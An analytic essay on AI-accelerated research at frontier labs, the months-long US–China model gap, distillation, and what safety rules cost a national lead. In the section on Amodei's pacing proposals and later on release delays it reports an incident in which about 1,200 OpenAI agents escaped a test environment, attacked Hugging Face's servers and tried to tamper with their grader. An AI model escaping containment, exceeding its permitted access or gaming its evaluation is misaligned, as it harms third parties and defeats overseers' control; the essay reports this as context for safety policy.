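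Each round of the loop also takes time, because developers have to train a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time. He shows that capability cannot grow toward infinity at a particular date, as some of the equations imply, unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, growth could still be faster than exponential. Frontier training runs can currently take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without starting from scratch.

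Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap in capability between the leading system and a rival "a few months behind", and so to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. How much the gap widens depends partly on the generation time he describes. A follower that stays six months behind trails by two generations if each one takes three months, and by six if each takes a month. If no generation could take less than a month, that follower would never be more than six generations behind, however capable the leader's AI became.

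### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether any of this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR is an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

METR's main measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as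 between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that the company had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI's share matters here because only the part of the speed-up due to AI could reinforce itself.

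Unreleased models were important to the estimate. Adding newer ones raised it from a speed-up of 1.7, the earlier figure in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration.

The estimate could be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports from the assessment that benchmarks favor tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also understate future progress if automating more of the research speeds it up further. In informal polls, employees said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little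 effort, and because a faster individual does not make a whole company faster to the same degree.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the evaluators also said Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration.

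Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also puts the share of its research and development that AI carried out with only broad human supervision at about 1% in March 2026 and 26% by August, as Chan and colleagues report.

These numbers don't measure how much faster research goes. If AI took over 26% of the work and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Employees told the evaluators that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, and that fully autonomous work would likely matter more soon.

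The amount of code produced is an even less reliable guide. In July, METR (2026) published an analysis of why Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code. The increase is consistent with two explanations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, but the extra code was worth little because other tasks held the research up. Or AI may have made coding only somewhat faster, and the extra code was very valuable.

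A doubling is also less than the three- to sixfold speed-up that Sytsma took from Eth and Davidson, which applies to a fully automated research process. So the measurements are consistent with the early part of their scenario but do not yet test the rest. The evaluators saw no sign that algorithms, data, or chips for training and experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. They were not confident in this because their understanding had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis.

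### Why a faster leader may not pull away

A company can double its pace without increasing its lead in months. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and doubles its pace today. The table compares a follower that doubles its pace six months later with one that never does, with progress measured in months at the old pace.

| Months from now | Leader's progress | Follower that speeds up after 6 months | Its delay behind the leader | Follower that never speeds up | Its delay behind the leader |
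|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 months | 6 | 6 months |
| 12 | 30 | 18 | 6 months | 12 | 9 months |
| 24 | 54 | 42 | 6 months | 24 | 15 months |

The follower that speeds up is always where the leader was six months earlier. Its distance from the leader doubles, from 6 to 12, and then stays the same. The other follower falls further behind every month. The two cases are identical for the first six months after the leader accelerates, so someone who measured the gap then could not tell which one was happening.

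The same reasoning applies to Sytsma's λx. If the leader and the follower both keep accelerating and stay six months apart, the gap in capability grows at the same rate as their pace. If their pace doubled every 17 months, the gap would too, as it does when λx is 0.5. In a run that ends with a 100-fold income gap, the follower might therefore be only six months behind.

To show that AI research was widening a lead in months, researchers would have to measure the follower's acceleration as well as the leader's. The evaluators studied only Anthropic. When they included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been accelerating more than its rivals, but the evaluators offered two other explanations. Its earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration was not real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than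 others.

Anthropic's rivals are also using AI to do research. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google says the same of almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas, according to Chan and colleagues. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that OpenAI reports strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028. Neither company has given outsiders as much access to its data as Anthropic has, so we don't know whether they are speeding up more or less than Anthropic.

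Anthropic's reason for its redactions is slight evidence that competitors could copy what speeds up its AI development. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which reproduces his statement. He also called the information commercially sensitive. If a written description would help competitors accelerate, at least part of the advantage lies in knowledge that can leak. The redactions may equally be a sign that the company can protect that knowledge for a while.

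Chan and colleagues think a country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they also think the spread of capabilities could preserve the balance between states.

### Whether followers could use the leader's AI

Whitfill, one of the two researchers who estimated r, doubts that self-improvement favors the leader at all. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor that can use GPT-8 could have it train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

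AI companies earn money by selling access to their models, and a model good enough to do AI research would be worth a great deal to customers. If the leader sold it to everyone, every developer could use the same AI for research, and those with the most chips would gain the most from it. People who describe a self-improving leader usually leave this out because they assume that only the leader can use its AI.

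The leader's obvious defense is to keep the model for itself. It could sell weaker general models, specialized models that can't help with AI research, or only the products that its AI makes. It could also limit how much any customer may use, since running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of computing power. A ban on competitors in its terms of service would be harder to enforce, because the leader would have to recognize AI research among its customers' other work. None of these measures would help if someone stole the model's weights.

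Companies already hold models back to some degree. The evaluators found three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, so competitors have a harder time training on it. Whitfill's competitor might therefore get GPT-8 only after the leader had used it for several months.

That delay weakens his objection but doesn't defeat it. If the leader releases every model four months after it starts using it, a competitor with similar chips gets each new research assistant four months late. The competitor would fall further behind only if the leader lengthened the delay or stopped releasing its best models.

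Stopping would cost the leader the revenue from its best product when it most needed money for chips. A company with a rich parent, like DeepMind, might manage this, and a government project would not need customers at all. A company that depends on sales would find it much harder, and its competitors would gain the customers it turned away.

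## How far behind the followers are, and why

Most of the measurable evidence on followers in AI comes from comparing Chinese models with American ones. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and no Chinese model has taken the lead in that time.

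### How researchers count the months

Epoch AI measures how far a Chinese model is behind by finding when an American model first matched its score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that this is a backward-looking gap. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level, and estimating it requires guessing how many chips and researchers the follower will have. The two gaps are equal only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes a forecast based on a measurement when it advises people to expect from China, about six months later, whatever worries them about today's best American AI.

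Margins of error in the scores also make the lag uncertain. DeepSeek released V3.2 on December 1, 2025, and Epoch AI put its score at 144.6, which American models had passed in mid-April, seven and a half months earlier. But the score could plausibly have been anywhere from 141.0 to 147.2. At the low end, V3.2 would have been about as good as an OpenAI model from January, ten months earlier, and at the high end it would have nearly matched an xAI model from July, less than five months earlier.

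The gap also grows between a follower's releases. Suppose a follower releases a model every 4 months, and each is 5 months behind the leader at release. Just before the next release, the follower's best model is 9 months behind, so the average gap is 7 months. Measuring only on release days understates the usual gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on LessWrong, avoids this by recording, for each level an open model reaches on a test, how much earlier a closed model reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 10 months behind on one such level, although it was closer to the frontier overall.

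Release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this, bringing it to about nine months, though the two months are the author's personal estimate.

Public tests can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. The LessWrong study found open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on nine tests with published questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on eight tests with secret questions. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the Norwegian researcher Havard Tveit Ihle got the same figures for Chinese models and thinks Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

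Other measurement choices can make China look further behind than it is. Many estimates cover only open-weight models, so they omit closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's Doubao. Benchmark scores also don't account for price. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests. A company that aims for cheap models may be closer to the leader in technique than its scores suggest.

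Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, produced one of the shortest recent estimates, which Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used METR's data on the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long human experts take. Closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and Mozilla estimates that open models reach the same length 4.4 months later. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. The estimate is also for models running in large data centers. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on a general index, a bigger gap than four months.

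In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for hacking ability in October.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 |
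| ChinaTalk, 2026 | The same, allowing for unreleased models | about 9 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed models | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Open and closed models | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Open and closed models | 8–10 |

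### Whether the gap has changed since 2023

The gap between open and closed models shrank during 2024 and has widened and narrowed since. In November 2024, Epoch AI thought open models were about a year behind, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. Meta's Llama 3.1 had taken 16 months to match GPT-4. The LessWrong study found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI then measured a lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The British institute thought the gap had narrowed from its estimate of six to ten months for most of 2025. The two groups' estimates for 2025 differ by more than either thinks the gap has changed since.

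Scores in points or percentages are even harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that Chinese models trailed by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. By March 2026, only 39 points separated the best American and Chinese models on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Arena's points work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that voters also preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, about 56% of the time, though small models like it do quite a bit worse on some tests.

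Chinese models looked strongest in the middle of 2026. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models' scores trailed those of US models by 9% in May and 6% in June. By September, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests by then, and some of the new ones were harder on Chinese models, so only part of the widening is real.

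Predicting the gap by extending a trend is risky. Mozilla, for example, calculated that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Two months later, people were predicting that the gap would instead widen to nine months. Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said early in 2026 that the gap might be widening. In June, after Zhipu released GLM-5.2, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

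These measurements are also too rough to show whether American developers' use of AI in research has begun to widen the lead. If American companies had sped up by a factor of 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, and Chinese companies had not sped up at all, a six-month gap would have grown to just under eight months in a year. The estimates in the table differ from one another by more than this increase.

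### What chips alone would predict

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated how large the gap would be if Chinese labs could not learn from American ones. According to ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours, it found that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, the institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months.

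A factor of 16 is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling of compute corresponds to 3.25 months. Distillation recovers 6.5 months, or two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining fourfold disadvantage accounts for the other 6.5 months, which fits the measured gap. The conversion rate looks reasonable because Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, which means it doubles every 3.4 months.

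The ratio of 16 is much less certain. Ho uses a rough factor of ten for the advantage of frontier companies over Chinese and open-model developers, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also uses ten. The *Foreign Affairs* estimate is about seven. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 14%. The table converts each ratio into months at 3.25 months per doubling and subtracts a measured gap of 6.5 months. The remainder is the most that learning from the leader could explain.

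| Source of the ratio | American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Left for learning from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| *Foreign Affairs* | 7 times | 9.1 months | 2.6 months |
| Federal Reserve | 5.3 times | 7.8 months | 1.3 months |

Going by the Federal Reserve's numbers, distillation would hardly matter. National totals are a poorer guide to each country's best model because they include computers that no leading lab uses. They would be the right measure, though, if a government pooled its companies' chips.

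The size of the measured gap matters just as much. If the American lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk's author believes, and compute alone would produce a 13-month lead, then what Chinese labs learn closes only four months of the gap. But the author also suspects that this learning is worth more than 6.5 months. If both were true, Chinese labs would be more than 15 months behind on their own, not the 13 months that the institute's compute ratio predicts.

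It is also unclear whether 3.25 months per doubling is the right rate for a follower, because the compute needed to match an existing model may fall much faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for the rate in its title, but a commenter thought that even 16 to 26 times was an overestimate and that 3 times was too low. If the compute needed to match a model fell 60-fold a year, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the model in about 8 months without buying more chips. At 20-fold a year it would take about 11 months, and at 3-fold about two and a half years.

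Ho sees no reason to expect Chinese labs to make up for their lack of chips by innovating much faster than labs with more compute. DeepSeek has made real advances in efficiency, and a company short of compute has a strong reason to look for them. But Ho points out that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas. Companies with plenty of compute developed most of the field's biggest innovations, and they can also learn from Chinese papers.

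### What followers learn from leaders

Distillation is an old and mostly uncontroversial technique. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cites a 2015 paper on it by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it, as CNAS (2026) notes. The dispute is about companies that train on a rival's outputs in violation of the rival's terms.

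Training on a leader's outputs helps followers because leaders' own training is now expensive. Once a developer has used up most of the text on the internet, it turns to reinforcement learning, setting its model problems and rewarding it for solving them, which takes a great many attempts. This and related techniques take up more than half of American firms' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower that trains on the finished solutions avoids most of the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

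Distillation works less well when the copy is much smaller than the original. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Ho reviewed several such cases and concluded, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. This is consistent with the institute's estimate of four times less, but both estimates rely on DeepSeek's experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap between leaders and followers could almost double without distillation.

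IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that training on a stronger model's outputs does not always improve a model, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert thinks developers still have to run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Congress to act against them. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, explains their progress. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" that American labs have turned into a political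 issue.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, because a follower saves effort in several ways besides distillation. It can skip approaches that the leader has shown to be useless. It can buy training problems and data for perhaps a tenth of what the leader paid a few months earlier. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, gossip and publish, and when spies steal them. Chinese companies learn from one another too. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say that DeepSeek gives away a strong base model, which the others improve with further training.

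Knowing that something is possible also helps followers, as it did after OpenAI released o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Ho points out that even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need about three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. The leader also gets ideas from its followers.

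These channels may keep a follower close to the leader, but none gets it past the leader. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, which was that distillation could close the gap but it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the leader that way.

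### What could change the gap

China depends heavily on American chips. 80,000 Hours reports that they will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and that Chinese companies get most of their access by renting chips in other countries. Domestic production is far behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the lag to American controls on chipmaking equipment and to buggy, poorly documented Chinese chip software. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

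An American rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because of reduced access to chips. If Chinese labs lost all the American chips in the 80,000 Hours estimate, the compute ratio would triple from 16 to 48. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would add about five months to the gap. This is an upper limit because the chips already in China would stay there.

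The effect of export controls may take time to appear in benchmarks. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls have more effect on a country's whole AI industry than on any single training run. A company short of chips can still put most of those it has into its best model and cut back on experiments and customer service. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less certain about later years, when China may make more of its own chips.

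American labs have also begun to defend against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut data harvesting by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue, but it expects people to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning is less effective in fields such as programming, where others can learn from the finished work and anyone can test whether it is correct.

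If the Institute for Progress is right and the defenses hold, the gap should grow from about 6.5 months toward 13. Because the chip rule arrived at almost the same time, that change wouldn't be a good test of how much Chinese progress came from copying. Comparing companies might help separate the effects of the defenses from those of the chip rule. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent startups depend on distillation more than divisions of large technology companies do, because those divisions have plenty of data from their companies' other products. If the startups fell behind ByteDance and the chip shortage hit them all equally, the defenses against distillation would be the likelier cause.

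Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, the United States tightens chip controls and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. In the second, the government leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic would gain commercially from the first, since the policies it recommends would weaken its competitors and promote exports of American AI. Anthropic also argues that a close race would make companies and governments reluctant to take time over safety.

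The lead Anthropic hopes for is optimistic. Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute, that is worth about 11 months, slightly less than the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require almost 170 times as much compute. Anthropic expects a longer lead than compute alone would give, because a leader with more compute can also discover better algorithms faster, increasingly by using its own models, but the claim that self-improving AI favors the leader is disputed. In March 2025, the think tank CSIS thought it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two, according to Lim (2025), *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.*

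Even the first scenario does not make the lead uncatchable. Anthropic writes that calling the competition a "race" falsely implies a finish line, and it expects the contest to continue. Its old pitch deck made the stronger prediction that nobody would be able to catch the leading companies.

### If leaders stopped releasing their best models

For more than three years, Chinese developers have reached each level of ability some months after American developers. Leads of that size have therefore been catchable, in the sense that the follower reaches the level the leader had. But American companies were selling access to their best models during those years, and Chinese companies could see what worked, train on the outputs and rent American chips. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* concludes that China has stayed six to eight months behind only by becoming more reliant on American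 technology. In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer's *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* proposed separating what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. Nobody has directly measured what they can do on their own.

If a leader kept its best model to itself, rivals could not distill it and might not even know which methods had worked, though leaks, theft and researchers who changed jobs would still help them. The 13-month estimate is a poor guide to that situation because it comes from a period when leaders released their models and people did most of the research.

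Withholding models would also distort measurements of the gap. If an American company stopped releasing new models for a year while it used them in its own research, Chinese models would keep improving and approach the last American model outsiders could test. Epoch AI's index would show the gap closing, even if the company's real lead had doubled.

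## How much of a lead safety measures would cost

A safety measure shortens a lead only if it slows the leader more than the follower. If American companies lost six weeks, and Chinese companies lost four as a result, the American lead would shrink by two weeks. Estimates of the lead lost to safety measures range from about a day to all of it, because people have very different measures in mind and disagree about how much a delay in the United States would also slow China.

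### A lead as time to spend

Some people want a lead mainly so that they can use part of it for safety work. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports on an early 2025 interview in which Dario Amodei wanted export controls to keep the United States two years ahead of China, so that American developers could spend some of that time on safeguards. He thought that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pressing on. Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in 2024.

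Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

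Two developments had persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and in July OpenAI had lost control of AI agents during a test of their hacking skills. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how about 1,200 agents escaped their closed environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's servers, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

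Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone and researchers could have learned little from studying them. Current models do show such behavior. He believed that an extra year or two of research on them, before AI reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. AI might do some of that research itself. The economics newsletter Noahpinion reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%, though the experiment covered only one problem and two people.

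But Amodei also wrote, in a passage that Qian quotes, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He puts that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. That is too short to provide an extra year or two, so his plan needs other measures. He wants tighter export controls to lengthen the lead, and talks with China, because a slowdown by both countries would not use it up.

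On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to build its successors, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. An agency could block a model's training as well as its release if its safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train". David Sacks had feared that the much weaker 2026 executive order would lead to licensing, and Amodei was now openly asking for something like it.

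OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. The proposal does not specify who would enforce any of this. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were applying similar standards.

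### Reports, tests and audits

The laws that American states have passed require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in November that the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

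Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in late 2025 that safety rules of this type would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a frontier model. He began with the cost of testing for dangerous abilities. He guessed that METR had a budget of $5 million a year and that Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, had $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would be at most 0.1% of the total.

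People at AI companies told him that the larger burdens would be complexity, staff and delay, and they suggested a total of 1%. He allowed perhaps another 1% for outside auditing and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next. Illinois has since adopted outside auditing.

On Alexander's figures, a country able to train a model 10 times as big as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as big with safety measures in place. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months of lead, so this 2% loss would shorten the lead by about three days. If Alexander's estimate was far too low and the true loss was 10%, the lead would shrink by about two weeks.

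He compared this with the effect of selling advanced chips to China, which some opponents of safety rules support. The Institute for Progress projected that large sales would cut the American advantage in compute from at least 10-fold to about twofold. At the same conversion rate, that would shorten the lead by seven and a half months, about 80 times as much as his 2% would.

Alexander was not even sure that safety rules would shorten the lead. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and better protection keeps out Chinese spies as well as criminals. Chip tracking, which safety advocates want for monitoring a future pause, would also make it harder to smuggle chips. And a modest rule that prevented a disaster might keep legislators from passing a much harsher rule in a panic.

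Alexander's estimate does not cover every AI law. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, requires institutions such as schools, hospitals and small businesses to check every year whether the AI they use to make decisions discriminates. This could slow the spread of AI through the economy. He considers such laws more dangerous to the American position than the measures his estimate covers, because China is counting on putting AI to use faster.

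Safety rules can also take little away from a company's lead because they change little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, suspects that an unwilling company could game risk reports without much difficulty. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate one of its own. He also thinks the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised them, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

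Having evaluators inside a company costs more than filing reports but is still affordable. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an embedded evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or 0.8% of a $25 billion training run. It is eight times Alexander's allowance for testing but still within his 1%.

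### Delays before release

Holding a finished model back for testing takes longer than writing a report, but it may not shrink the lead. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies keep building at full speed and delay only the public release. Suppose Chinese labs gain about six months by learning from American models. If American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true gap would stay about the same or grow.

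The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese labs would trail by about 13 months if they learned nothing from American ones. Once they were that far behind, holding models back for longer would not set them back any further.

Safety measures would cost the leading companies mostly in lost sales. According to ChinaTalk, American companies would lose revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese labs. A company that waited alone would lose customers to its American rivals. That gives it a good reason to want a common rule, but it is weak evidence that the rule would help China.

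Delaying a model's release would not prevent harm it does before it is released, which is the danger that prompted Amodei's proposals. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running a model that OpenAI had not released, and the attack happened during OpenAI's own testing. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess a model's risks before they begin training it and before they use it themselves.

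### Six weeks out of seven months

Anthropic has gone further than delaying releases. It postponed pretraining, the initial training of its next model, from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident caused the delay, and Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American companies usually stay within a few months of each other and China is seldom more than a year behind them.

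If the United States is seven months ahead, six weeks is about a fifth of its lead. The lead would shrink by that much only if American progress stopped completely and Chinese labs continued at full speed, and neither is likely. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and Amodei expects this to make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The table shows how a seven-month lead would change if every leading American company did the same. In the last column, two of the six weeks are made up.

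| Chinese progress during the six weeks | American progress stops | American companies make up two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Lead shrinks by 6 weeks (20%) | Shrinks by 4 weeks (13%) |
| Half speed | Shrinks by 3 weeks (10%) | Shrinks by 1 week (3%) |
| None | No change | Grows by 2 weeks |

Chinese labs would probably not slow down immediately. A follower seven months behind can keep learning from models that are already public, and it would notice the delay only when the next American model came out six weeks late. The lead might therefore shrink at first and then recover. Anyone who measured it during the delay would overestimate how much caution would reduce it in the end.

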